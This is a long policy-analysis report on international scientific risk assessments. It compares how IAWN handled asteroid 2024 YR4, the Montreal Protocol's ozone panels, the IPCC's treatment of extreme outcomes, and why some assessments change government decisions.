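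IAWN sent its notice on 29 January, and the UN space office forwarded it to member states the next day. IAWN's *Potential Asteroid Impact Notification* (2025) put the chance of impact at 1.3% and the asteroid's size at 40–90 metres. The possible impact sites stretched from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia, and blast damage could reach 50 km from the site. IAWN forecast that by April the chance could rise to a couple of tens of percent, or more probably fall back below 1%.

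NASA asked other organisations not to publish detailed maps of the possible impact sites, because the errors would be large. An amateur published a fairly accurate one anyway. A newspaper then added several countries when it redrew the map, and some smaller papers copied the mistake.

The asteroid appeared to meet all three conditions for SMPAG to start planning missions, since the best estimate of its size was about 60 metres. But at its meeting on 5 February, the group decided that it was too early to recommend specific missions and that it would reconsider around the end of April. The conditions are only guidance, so the group could wait. More observations were coming, and most of the possible results would make a mission unnecessary.

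However, waiting had a larger downside than it seemed to. After April the asteroid would be too faint to see from the ground until 2028, four years before the possible impact. A NASA team later calculated that a spacecraft would have had to leave in December 2025 to reach the asteroid by early 2027, and Brent Barbee, the engineer who led the work, said nobody could build one that fast. If the probability had stayed at 3%, the group would have had three months less to plan a mission that was already too late.

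The probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked on 18 February at 3.1% by JPL's calculation, 2.8% by ESA's and 2.3% by NEODyS's. The next day, observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved ESA's figure, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*. By 21 February the chance was below 1%. IAWN spent a few more days confirming this, and its *Final Notification* (2025) on 24 February put the chance at 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000. At least 63 telescopes and other instruments had contributed more than 500 observations.

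### How unusual was it?

Asteroid 2024 YR4's peak rating on the Palermo scale depends on the probability of impact, the time until the possible impact, and the impact energy. ESA put the probability at 2.8% (PI = 0.028). The time from 18 February 2025 to the possible impact on 22 December 2032 is 7.84 years. The energy would have been about 8 megatons; Astronomy's *Asteroid 2024 YR4's odds of hitting Earth in 2032* gives 7.7.

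fB = 0.03 × 8^(−0.8) ≈ 0.0057 per year

PS = log10(0.028 / (0.0057 × 7.84)) ≈ log10(0.63) ≈ −0.2

This matches ESA's published peak, the highest for any asteroid in two decades. It means the impact was 63% as likely as a random impact of at least the same energy before the end of 2032. ESA concluded that the case was not so unusual.

That conclusion depends on two uncertain inputs. The first is size, which astronomers could estimate only from the asteroid's brightness. A dark object must be larger than a pale one to look as bright. Energy rises with the cube of the diameter, so the range of 40–90 metres corresponds to about 3–34 megatons, and to Palermo values from −0.5 to +0.3.

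The background frequency matters more. The formula gives one impact of at least 8 megatons every 176 years, using a 1994 estimate based largely on lunar crater counts. Farnocchia put the average interval for an asteroid of this size at about 5,000 years. With that rate, 2024 YR4 was 18 times as likely to hit as a random object, and its Palermo value would be about +1.3. Keeping the old rate makes it easier to compare scores from different years, but that rate is a poor basis for telling the public that a danger is ordinary.

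### The Moon

The Moon stayed within the region of the asteroid's possible positions after the Earth had left it. The chance of a lunar impact on the same day was about 1% in early March 2025 and 4.3% by June, which was higher than the chance of an Earth impact had ever been. Debris from a lunar impact might have endangered satellites. But the triggers cover only impacts on the Earth, and Borzych notes that neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had any instructions to monitor lunar impacts.

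The James Webb Space Telescope measured the heat of asteroid 2024 YR4 in March 2025, which narrowed the estimate of its diameter to 60 metres, give or take 7. The telescope observed it again in February 2026, and on 5 March NASA and ESA reported that the chance of it hitting the Moon had fallen to zero, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*. The asteroid should pass about 21,000 km above the Moon's surface.

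### Why astronomers can give a probability

Asteroids follow the laws of gravity, which physicists know very well, so nearly all the uncertainty about 2024 YR4's path came from errors in measuring its position. Astronomers can estimate those errors from thousands of other measurements, and they can test a prediction by checking where the asteroid is on the next clear night. They can estimate the long-run rate of impacts from craters and a growing catalogue of asteroids.

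A war is harder to forecast than an asteroid impact because it depends on the intentions of governments, which may change their plans if they read a forecast. Someone who designs a pathogen can choose one that existing vaccines do not stop. Experts can still estimate the chances of such events, but they may wait decades to learn whether their estimates were good, and a single war or attack would be weak evidence either way.

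Even for asteroids, good impact probabilities exist only for objects that astronomers have found. ESA reports that they know of fewer than 20,000 of the roughly half a million asteroids about the size of 2024 YR4. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile and a NASA space telescope due to launch no earlier than September 2027 should together find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current surveys. Warnings will therefore become more common even though the danger has not changed, and governments will have to get used to warnings that are followed by an all-clear.

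### Food, shelter and recovery

The asteroid 2024 YR4, which could have destroyed a city, tested the networks. Asteroids of 50–140 metres can do that if they strike land, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025). Rhodes and Kemp estimate that an asteroid would have to be more than a kilometre across to cool the planet directly, but think that one of 140 metres to a kilometre could cause a global catastrophe indirectly.

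Neither network plans for how people would eat, find shelter or rebuild after such an impact. The trigger for preparations on the ground relies on officials being able to map a band of possible impact sites and help the people living along it. That works for a 60-metre asteroid, but after a one-kilometre impact, harvests could fail on every continent for lack of sunlight, as they might after a nuclear war, and the band would do little to identify who needed help. Rhodes and Kemp found that food, shelter and rebuilding are left to general disaster relief arrangements, which normally rely on unaffected countries to send aid.

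IAWN has begun to involve emergency services more. At its February 2026 meeting, members supported another joint exercise with SMPAG and suggested a scenario with a chance of impact above 10% to give emergency responders, particularly Canadian ones, a role (IAWN, 2026). In August the network circulated a practice notice, marked throughout as an exercise, about an invented asteroid, 2026 PDC27 (IAWN, 2026). Rehearsing with local responders is useful, but it mainly prepares them for an impact that one country could handle.

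### No equivalent for volcanoes

Volcanoes have no equivalent of IAWN or SMPAG. National observatories watch the volcanoes in their own countries, and nine regional centres warn aircraft about ash. No international body has to tell every government when the chance of a very large eruption passes an agreed level, and no group of agencies plans the response.

This is hard to justify by the size of the risk. By the Palermo formula, an impact of 47,000 megatons or more happens about once in 180,000 years, a chance of about 1 in 1,800 per century. Cassidy and Mani's estimate for a civilisation-threatening eruption, 1 in 6 per century, is about 300 times higher. Astronomers have also found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre, while many dangerous volcanoes have few or no monitoring instruments.

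Volcanologists could not promise that three centres would all calculate the same probability, partly because nobody can observe magma as precisely as an orbit and a restless volcano may calm down without erupting. They could still agree on triggers based on signs such as swelling ground, earthquakes and gas.

Politics might be the larger obstacle. The possible impact sites of 2024 YR4 crossed three continents, so the warning did not single out any one country. A volcano is in one country, whose government would bear the cost of evacuations and lost tourism after a false alarm, and might not want a foreign committee to announce the danger first.

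## What have the ozone and climate assessments achieved?

People who propose a new scientific panel usually model it on either the ozone assessments or the climate assessments. Governments have phased out 99.5% of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which serves the ozone treaties. Over roughly the same period, yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have grown by more than 60%, despite six rounds of reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

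### Three panels with a deadline in the treaty

The ozone layer, which lies about 15 to 30 km up in the stratosphere, absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, drift up there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs and some related chemicals. Article 6 requires the treaty's members, known as parties, to reassess the limits at least every four years from 1990, with help from expert panels. There are three:

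- The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the state of the ozone layer and the gases that affect it.
- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies what extra ultraviolet radiation does to people, crops and ecosystems.
- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel works out which uses of the chemicals industry could give up, how soon and at what cost. Many of its experts work for companies that make or use them.

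Scientists control the text of the ozone science assessment, and governments do not negotiate the wording. For the 2026 edition, a timetable from NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, scheduled outside experts to review the drafts in April and the panel to settle the executive summary at a meeting in Geneva in July. The summary is 55 pages long, and the full report is due at the end of December (NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026)).

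Article 2(9) lets governments act on the findings quickly. At their yearly meeting, they can adopt an "adjustment" that deepens the cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers. It normally binds every party six months after official notice, without ratification. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The parties have always reached consensus on adjustments, but the possibility of a vote probably gives countries less reason to hold out. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

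### The hole that no model predicted

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. Nobody had predicted such a loss. A year earlier, the US National Research Council had estimated that CFCs would eventually reduce the world's ozone by 2–4%.

The models treated the stratosphere as a mixture of gases, so they left out reactions involving the thin clouds that form there in the cold of the Antarctic winter. Chlorine and bromine interact with the cloud particles and then destroy ozone, while a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps the cold air that the clouds need (NOAA, 2026). A small team that had taken the same measurement for almost 30 years discovered the ozone hole. Satellites had also recorded the low values, but NASA's software had flagged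 them as possible errors.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had agreed on what caused the ozone hole, and the negotiators deliberately did not discuss it. In the same weeks, research aircraft flew into the hole from Chile and found that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide, a by-product of ozone destruction, was highest. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists that NASA organised with other US and UN agencies, concluded that human-made chlorine was the main cause of the hole. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that month that it would stop making them.

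The assessors then added the cloud reactions to their models and gave governments a simpler measure of danger, the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere. The ozone hole had appeared after chlorine passed about 2 parts per billion, so assessors could compare policies by when each would bring chlorine back below that level. Their advice then depended less on anything else the models had missed.

### From a finding to a decision

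The first revisions of the treaty show how the procedure works:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 1987 | Governments agree to halve the production and use of CFCs by about 1999 |
| 1989 | The science panel reports that chlorine, then about 3 parts per billion, would at least double even if every country complied. The technology experts report that industry could replace nearly all CFCs by 2000 |
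| June 1990 | In London, the parties adopt an adjustment that ends CFC production in developed countries by 2000 |
| March 1991 | The adjustment takes effect |
| Late 1991 | The science panel reports that ozone is also thinning over the middle latitudes in spring and summer |
| November 1992 | In Copenhagen, the parties bring the end date forward to 1996 |

In London, the parties also added two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. This required an amendment, which took effect in August 1992, 17 months after the adjustment. Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs.

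### What the treaty prevented

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues published a simulation of the "world avoided", in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the ozone present in 1980 was gone by 2065, and the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern summers. A 2021 study led by Paul Young estimated that the world would have been about 2.5°C warmer by 2100 without the Montreal Protocol, because CFCs are strong greenhouse gases and the extra ultraviolet radiation would have harmed plants that absorb carbon dioxide.

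These are probably the best estimates anyone has of a global catastrophe that governments prevented, but they rely on the unlikely assumption that production would have grown 3% a year from 1987 to 2065, a tenfold increase. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and governments would surely have done more as sunburn and skin cancer increased. But CFCs last for decades, so a late response would still have left the ozone layer badly damaged for most of the century.

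The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole appeared (WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*).

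The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole's ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, over a quarter below the 1990–2010 average (WMO 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years because the polar vortex was unusually strong. In November, NOAA reported Newman's estimate that this hole would have been one to two million square miles larger at the chemical levels of 2000. Suzanne Paulson of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Scientific American that healing had been slower than scientists predicted (Kovac 2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*).

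### Findings that have not led to decisions

The Montreal Protocol does not limit feedstocks, which are ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Negotiators assumed that production would decline and that only 0.5% of it would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that feedstock use instead rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes. At current rates, these emissions would delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, with a range of six to 11.

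Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) gives a new recovery date of about 2073, which seems to conflict with WMO's date of 2040 for most of the world. The 2073 date probably marks when ozone-depleting chemicals return to their 1980 level. Ozone should return to its own 1980 level sooner, partly because greenhouse gases cool the stratosphere, which slows ozone loss outside the polar regions.

The parties postponed a decision on feedstocks at their November 2025 meeting, as IISD reported. A year later in Kigali, they discussed HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product. Two of the panels showed that the atmosphere contains more HFC-23 than governments' reports account for. The parties encouraged countries to share data voluntarily and asked the science panel for more analysis. They did not tighten any limits and could not agree on terms for hosting new monitoring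 stations, most of which would be in the global South.

Independent measurements reveal gaps between what countries report and what they emit. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, which countries claimed to have stopped producing, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other scientists traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. The HFC-23 decision could be a first step towards a similar fall in emissions, or it could delay one.

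### How the IPCC writes a summary

The IPCC has 195 member governments and three working groups. The first covers the physical science of climate change, the second its impacts and how people can adapt, and the third ways to cut emissions. Volunteer authors review published research. For the first group's part of the Sixth Assessment, published in 2021, 234 authors drew on more than 14,000 studies and answered about 78,000 review comments.

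Governments approve each IPCC working group's summary for policymakers line by line, at a meeting with the lead authors that lasts a week or more. Delegations can propose changes to any sentence, and the authors can refuse changes that contradict the underlying chapters. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia objected to the phrase "very high confidence" in a sentence about the effects of warming on nature, and the final text used "high confidence" instead. In 2014 governments removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, which some feared would affect the coming climate negotiations. The charts stayed in the full report, which governments accept as a whole without editing.

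Governments can also block a report before anyone writes it. In October 2026 they failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when the Seventh Assessment should appear, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Some governments want all three reports in 2028, in time for the Paris Agreement's second global stocktake, a review of the world's progress on climate. Others think this would politicise the science and rush the authors, whom the IPCC selected only in August 2025.

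By the end of the October meeting, delegates had narrowed the choice to four timetables (Bomzan, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network). In all four, the physical science report appears by May 2028 and the other two reports come after June 2028, when the technical phase of the stocktake ends. Governments are therefore arguing mostly about whether the later reports can inform the political talks at the end of 2028. This week they agreed a budget for 2027 but again put off the timeline (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026)). The ozone panels avoid this dispute because the Montreal Protocol sets their deadline.

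### What "very likely" means

IPCC authors express uncertainty in two ways. Likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence is rated from very low to very high, without numbers, based on how good the evidence is and how well different studies agree.

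The Sixth Assessment uses both the likelihood and confidence scales in its statement on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. It gives a best estimate of 3°C and a *very likely* range of 2°C (*high confidence*) to 5°C (*medium confidence*). This means there is at least a 90% chance that the true value lies in that range, with more confidence in the lower end than the upper. If half of the remaining chance of up to 10% is on the high side, the chance of more than 5°C could be as much as 1 in 20. By comparison, the asteroid network warns governments when the chance of an impact reaches 1 in 100.

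In a 2009 experiment, David Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from IPCC reports and found that they took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as a probability above 90%, to mean one well below that. The IPCC's likelihood terms are also least informative for rare events. A danger with a 9% chance and one with a 0.1% chance can both count as "very unlikely", although the first is 90 times as probable.

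### Extreme outcomes and the sea-level case

In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected 18 to 59 cm of sea-level rise by the 2090s. The figures left out any rapid acceleration in the ice sheets' flow into the sea, because scientists could not yet model it. The summary stated this, but the range still misled many readers, who took 59 cm as the worst case.

The 2021 report handled the problem differently. It gave a *likely* range of 63 cm to 1.01 m of sea level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. It added that a rise approaching 2 m could not be ruled out (low confidence), because scientists do not understand well how fast ice cliffs and ice shelves might collapse. The summary's chart shows this higher estimate as a dashed line above the main range. An engineer designing a sea wall needs the higher estimate, since a *likely* range leaves up to a one-third chance of a rise above or below it.

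The dashed line is an example of what the Sixth Assessment called a low-likelihood, high-impact storyline. A storyline is a physically consistent account of how an outcome could come about, with no probability attached. The assessment used the same approach for warming well above the *very likely* range, and discussed a collapse of the Atlantic currents that help keep Europe mild. Because storylines have no probabilities, planners cannot compare them with other dangers, a drawback they share with the UN nuclear war panel's focus on consequences.

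The sea-level storyline is also some evidence against the fear that governments will remove worst cases from any text they have to approve, since delegates accepted the 2 m figure in the summary. It probably helped that the figure implied no blame for any country and was labelled low confidence.

The sharpest criticism of the IPCC is that its reports pay too little attention to high levels of warming. In *Betting on the best case* (2021), Florian Jehn, Luke Kemp and colleagues counted how often IPCC reports mention each level of warming and compared the counts with the likelihood of each level. They found that the reports mention 1.5°C and 2°C far too often, and 3°C and above far too rarely. In a second study in 2022, they found that more recent reports focus more on lower temperatures.

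One main answer is that governments asked for some of the shift toward lower temperatures. They adopted the 1.5°C and 2°C goals in the Paris Agreement of 2015 and requested a special report on 1.5°C, which the IPCC published in 2018. The other is that counting mentions of temperatures misses much of the research on severe warming. Many studies of climate impacts use very high emissions scenarios and name the scenario instead of the temperature, so a word count could overlook them. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie argued in 2022, in reply to a related paper by Kemp and colleagues, that impact studies rely too heavily on these scenarios.

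Both sides can be right, because researchers have run many models of a very hot world, but most of those studies look at one effect at a time, such as crop yields. Kemp and colleagues want to know whether several effects could combine, such as whether harvests failing in several regions at once could lead to war. An assessment body that only reviews published work cannot answer this until somebody does the research.

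The Seventh Assessment should cover extreme outcomes more fully. In the outline governments agreed in early 2025, the first working group's report has a chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and low-likelihood, high-impact events. The next climate model runs will omit the highest emissions path, which their designers no longer consider plausible. Severe warming would then come mainly from a climate more sensitive than expected, so the upper end of the sensitivity range matters more.

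### Why governments acted on one and not the other

The IPCC has influenced climate policy. Its first report, in 1990, helped start negotiations on the UN climate convention of 1992, and many governments took their target of net zero emissions by 2050 from its 2018 special report. But the November 2026 climate summit ended with a text that did not mention fossil fuels, although dozens of countries objected (PBS News, *Experts say failed climate talks could worsen inequality, but progress not stalled*, 2026).

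One explanation is that ozone depletion was an easier problem than climate change. A few dozen companies made nearly all CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Fossil fuels supply around 80% of the world's energy, and some governments depend on them for most of their income. Replacing CFCs was also far cheaper than replacing fossil fuels would be.

In 1987, however, companies still had to work out how to replace CFCs. Electronics companies thought they needed them to clean circuit boards, but within a few years many found that they could use water-based cleaners or skip the cleaning. Edward Parson's 2003 history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* gives much of the credit to the technology panel, whose engineers came from competing companies and knew which uses their own firms could give up. Once several firms had shown that a use was unnecessary, others found it hard to tell their governments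 that it was essential.

The treaty's design also helped. Parties restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so joining was safer than waiting. A fund pays developing countries' costs. In Kigali the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million is new money.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) help test these explanations. Industry adopted them to replace CFCs because they do not harm ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties added them to the Montreal Protocol through the Kigali Amendment, which could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to WMO. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Governments therefore acted on a climate problem that had few producers, workable substitutes and a treaty with a fund. Because HFCs had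 all three, this case cannot show which of them mattered.

The quality of the science probably explains little of the difference, since the IPCC's reports are at least as thorough as the ozone panels'. The ozone assessments have a technology panel that answers parties' questions about particular products, and the IPCC has no equivalent. According to a meeting report from the Ozone Secretariat, Woodcock, one of the panel's leaders, told the parties in July 2026 that its advice was always policy-neutral, and that slow decisions by regulators could still limit which alternatives were available. The IPCC's third working group reviews research on cutting emissions across whole economies, and no meeting of governments is set up to turn its findings into a binding limit on a particular fuel.

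## How do these bodies compare on extreme outcomes and influence?

Of the seven bodies compared below, only two report to someone with a formal duty to respond. The OPCW's Director-General must respond to his board, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol must review their limits at least every four years.

| Body | Who receives the report | Must they respond? | Does it give probabilities? | Are worst cases part of its task? | What can follow |
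|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR | UN General Assembly | No | Yes, the cancer risk per person at stated doses | Not so far; it has studied accidents after they happened | Dose limits and safety standards that other organisations write |
| Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War | UN General Assembly | No | Not for the chance of war | Yes | Nothing binding |
| GPMB | Political leaders in general | No | No | Only as background to its work on readiness | Nothing binding |
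| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | Director-General, who passes it to states | The Director-General must; states need not | No | No | New entries on the treaty's schedules, or action by the Director-General |
| IAWN | All UN member states | No | Yes, to a fraction of a percent | Asteroids of any size, but not the loss of food afterwards | Preparations and mission planning at agreed thresholds |
| Ozone panels | Members of the Montreal Protocol | Yes, by reviewing their limits | Mostly ranges around projections | Not as a separate task | Binding cuts, six months after notice |
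| IPCC | 195 governments and the UN climate talks | They approve the summary but need not act on it | Yes, through likelihood terms | Partly, as storylines | Targets that governments set for themselves |

The ozone panels and the OPCW's board have the most direct route to a binding decision, but their task does not include describing the worst that could happen. The nuclear war panel does have that task, but no one is required to act on its report. Governments are probably more willing to bind themselves on narrow questions, such as whether to add a chemical to a list, because they can foresee roughly what the answer will require of them.

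### Five ways to treat an extreme outcome

**Probability with triggers.** Agreed triggers spare governments an argument in the middle of an emergency, but they are only as good as the probability behind them. Astronomers learned within two months that 2024 YR4 would miss the Earth. A forecast of nuclear war could take centuries to check. Suppose that one panel puts the chance of war at 1% a year, another puts it at 0.2%, and 50 years then pass without a war:

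chance of 50 quiet years at 1% a year = 0.99^50 ≈ 61%

chance of 50 quiet years at 0.2% a year = 0.998^50 ≈ 90%

Half a century of evidence would favour the lower estimate by only about 1.5 to 1, although the estimates differ fivefold.

Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with people's and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. He stressed that these estimates are very uncertain, but Sundaram and Mani report criticism that they are subjective and take too little account of the evidence.

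A probability can also mislead if readers forget which event it describes. Ord's estimate for volcanoes and the much higher one by Cassidy and Mani could both be right because they are for different events. Rhodes and Kemp cite a third rate that could also be right, one super-eruption (the largest kind) every 17,000 years, or about 1 in 170 per century.

Assessing a hazard's consequences without estimating its probability lets experts from rival governments work together without judging one another's intentions. The results can also apply to more than one hazard, since a model of how crops respond to lost sunlight is useful for both eruptions and asteroid impacts.

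A vivid scenario can seem likelier than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the chances of events in 1983. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations at about 0.1%. Another group put the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break at about 0.5%, although the two events together cannot be likelier than the break alone. A report that traces a war from the first explosion through the crop failures that follow could mislead its readers in the same way.

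The OPCW's board uses capability review, which examines what people can newly do with chemistry. This method suits technologies, which become more dangerous as tools get cheaper and easier to use, and it can find a problem before anyone has died from it. But reviewers depend on what others publish or share, and without estimates of harm they struggle to rank their concerns. Rhodes and Kemp write that treaty bodies' scientific reviews tend to cover recent developments and the near future.

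Readiness indicators track whether a government has laboratories, plans and stockpiles, which it can check every year even if nobody knows which disease will come next. They mislead when a country's services are worse than its paperwork suggests, as the health security rankings showed in 2020. They also barely measure scale. A team that can trace the contacts of 100 patients in a week scores well but would be no help with a million patients.

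UNSCEAR declines to estimate deaths by multiplying tiny doses by huge populations, so it avoids publishing death tolls that nobody could check. Such estimates extrapolate down from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to people who received a thousandth of their dose or less. Assessors of catastrophes have to extrapolate up, from disasters that killed millions to ones that might kill billions. If UNSCEAR is too cautious, it leaves out deaths too few to detect among ordinary cancers, whereas an equally cautious catastrophe panel would leave out the very risks it was set up to assess.

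Volcanoes have no international assessor, so they are a useful test of how much the choice of method matters:

- Triggers would be hard to set up. Rhodes and Kemp found no standard international alert levels, and an international database of volcanic unrest let contributors withhold new data for two years.
- A study of consequences could start now, because the effect of a given cooling on harvests does not depend on which volcano erupts.
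- A capability review would have little to examine apart from new monitoring instruments.
- Readiness indicators could include how many months of food each country stores.
- A body that refused to extrapolate would have to stop at about the size of Tambora in 1815, the largest eruption in recorded history.

### Why some assessments change decisions

The best-known explanation comes from a research programme on environmental assessments involving William Clark of Harvard. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, describe how the team first expected a report's content, and the links between its authors and its users, to explain most of its influence. Halfway through, they concluded that reports were the wrong thing to study in almost every case. The process around a report mattered more, as scientists and officials collected data, argued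 and learned from one another. They also concluded that users must see three qualities in an assessment:

- **Salience:** the information is relevant to a decision they have to make.
- **Credibility:** the facts and methods are sound.
- **Legitimacy:** the process was fair and took account of the people with a stake in the result.

Each audience judges these qualities for itself. Governments accepted UNSCEAR's Fukushima findings as credible, while many campaigners did not. The team thought an assessment needs enough of all three qualities to have influence, but may fail even then. This makes the theory hard to refute, because a trusted report that governments ignore is consistent with it. Only a report that had influence without one of the qualities would count against it.

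Measures that strengthen one quality often weaken another. The IPCC's line-by-line approval gives governments a stake in the text, but it slows the work and can weaken the findings. *Information as Influence* (Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, 2002) argues that an institution balances these qualities through its rules on who takes part, how it frames the problem and what it covers. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examines the same trade-offs in water management, El Niño forecasting and fisheries. Global Strategy Lab (2025) raised similar trade-offs for a planned panel on antimicrobial resistance, whose designers had to weigh inclusiveness against efficiency and scientific independence against responsiveness to politics.

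The programme's own case studies give mixed support for the theory. Liliana Andonova found that Polish and Bulgarian officials responded differently to assessments for the European Union and the World Bank because the assessors had run the process differently in each country, from data collection to the final report. But Stacy VanDeveer attributed the growing influence of acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe mainly to political change there, not to better assessments. Clark's team presented the book as a way to develop propositions for others to test. Oliver and Pearce relied on the same three qualities after COVID-19 in *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking*, which shows how widely researchers have adopted the theory but does not test it.

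The main rival explanation is that governments act when it is in their interest. Many scholars of international relations expect officials to suspect that foreign science is an attempt to manipulate them, and to ignore it when security or economic interests are at stake. A related explanation is treaty design, which can change what is in a government's interest. In *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Rhodes and Kemp attribute the recovery of the ozone layer largely to the Montreal Protocol's enforcement and its limits on trade with countries outside the treaty.

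### Testing the explanations on the cases

Comparing ozone with climate cannot show whether an assessment's influence depends on its own qualities or on countries' incentives to act. The ozone assessments were relevant, trusted and fair, but CFCs were also fairly cheap to replace and the treaty penalised countries that stayed out, so either explanation would predict success.

Comparing one body's advice on different subjects is more useful than comparing different bodies, because the experts and procedures stay much the same. The ozone panels' findings on CFCs led to deeper cuts within about a year, while their findings on feedstocks and HFC-23 have so far led to postponement and requests for more data. The OPCW's members created an education board about a year after their advisers recommended more work on education, but took 19 years after the Moscow siege to rule on aerosols that make people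 unconscious. The advice probably varied less in quality than in how much acting on it would cost or embarrass particular governments.

Among the cases, these comparisons best support the view that interests matter most. However, treaty design may explain part of the ozone example, because the Montreal Protocol does not limit feedstocks and its quick procedure covers only chemicals it already limits.

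Several cases fit the three-qualities theory badly. In 1987 governments agreed to halve CFCs before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. In the 1980s nuclear winter research may have influenced Reagan and Gorbachev before the UN published an official study. The General Assembly had mandated that study, which should have given it more legitimacy, but it is hard to find any decision it changed.

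The interests view has trouble explaining why the 2019 pandemic warning had so little effect, since preparedness was cheap, no large industry stood to lose from it, and almost every country would have gained. The three-qualities theory explains this better, because leaders had no pending decision that the warning could inform, and the board had no mandate to report to governments as a group. But that theory does not easily explain why funding still fell short after COVID-19 had made the subject highly relevant.

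The interests view can still hold if it includes the interests of ministers, whom voters seldom reward for preventing a disaster. This is plausible and fits the evidence on US disaster spending. But if "interests" can mean those of a country, an industry or a minister, whichever fits the result, the view can explain any outcome.

The answer also depends on what counts as influence. *One World or Two* (2017) describes the IPCC as a significant indirect contributor to the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, but someone who looked only at yearly emissions might see little effect. Clark and colleagues first looked for changes in policy and behaviour, then also looked for changes in beliefs, agendas and who takes part in a debate. By that broader standard, most assessments have some influence. *Examining Climate Policy-Making Through a Critical Model of Evidence Use* (2022) criticises the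 assumption, common among climate scientists and campaigners, that impartial expertise can lead directly to rational decisions.

Seven bodies are too few to separate the possible causes of influence. Five yes-or-no factors (the three qualities, the cost of acting and a binding procedure) have 32 possible combinations, and seven bodies can cover at most seven. People who judge whether a warning was "salient" usually already know whether governments heeded it, which can bias their judgement. The hazards also differ in how easy they are to fix, since factories could replace CFCs but nobody can prevent a volcanic eruption.

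There is also no control group of hazards without an international assessor. Volcanoes come closest, since they lack one and get little money, but the lack of an assessor could be a cause or a result of that neglect. In a related warning, Pearce (2017) argues that it is risky to copy the IPCC without first working out what role it plays. The IPCC's apparent success led governments to set up a similar body for biodiversity in 2012 and prompted calls for others.

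### What nobody covers

Two reviews have mapped which catastrophic risks international institutions cover. In 2019, Rhodes and Kemp listed the coverage and gaps for eight hazards and two underlying problems, inequality and ecological collapse. Sundaram and Mani updated parts of that review in 2025. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge wrote both reviews, and the later one takes much of its list of gaps from the earlier one, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Rhodes and Kemp could not assess how far intelligence agencies share warnings with one another.

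Both reviews found that institutions govern each hazard separately and rarely consider catastrophic scale. Rhodes and Kemp argue that climate governance focuses on average outcomes and that its main treaties have no way to trigger a rapid response if a tipping point approaches. The UN's disaster risk office works mainly on natural disasters well below the catastrophic threshold. Sundaram and Mani found it unclear whether anyone considers the most extreme scenarios even for biological threats and nuclear war, which they chose as examples of relatively advanced governance.

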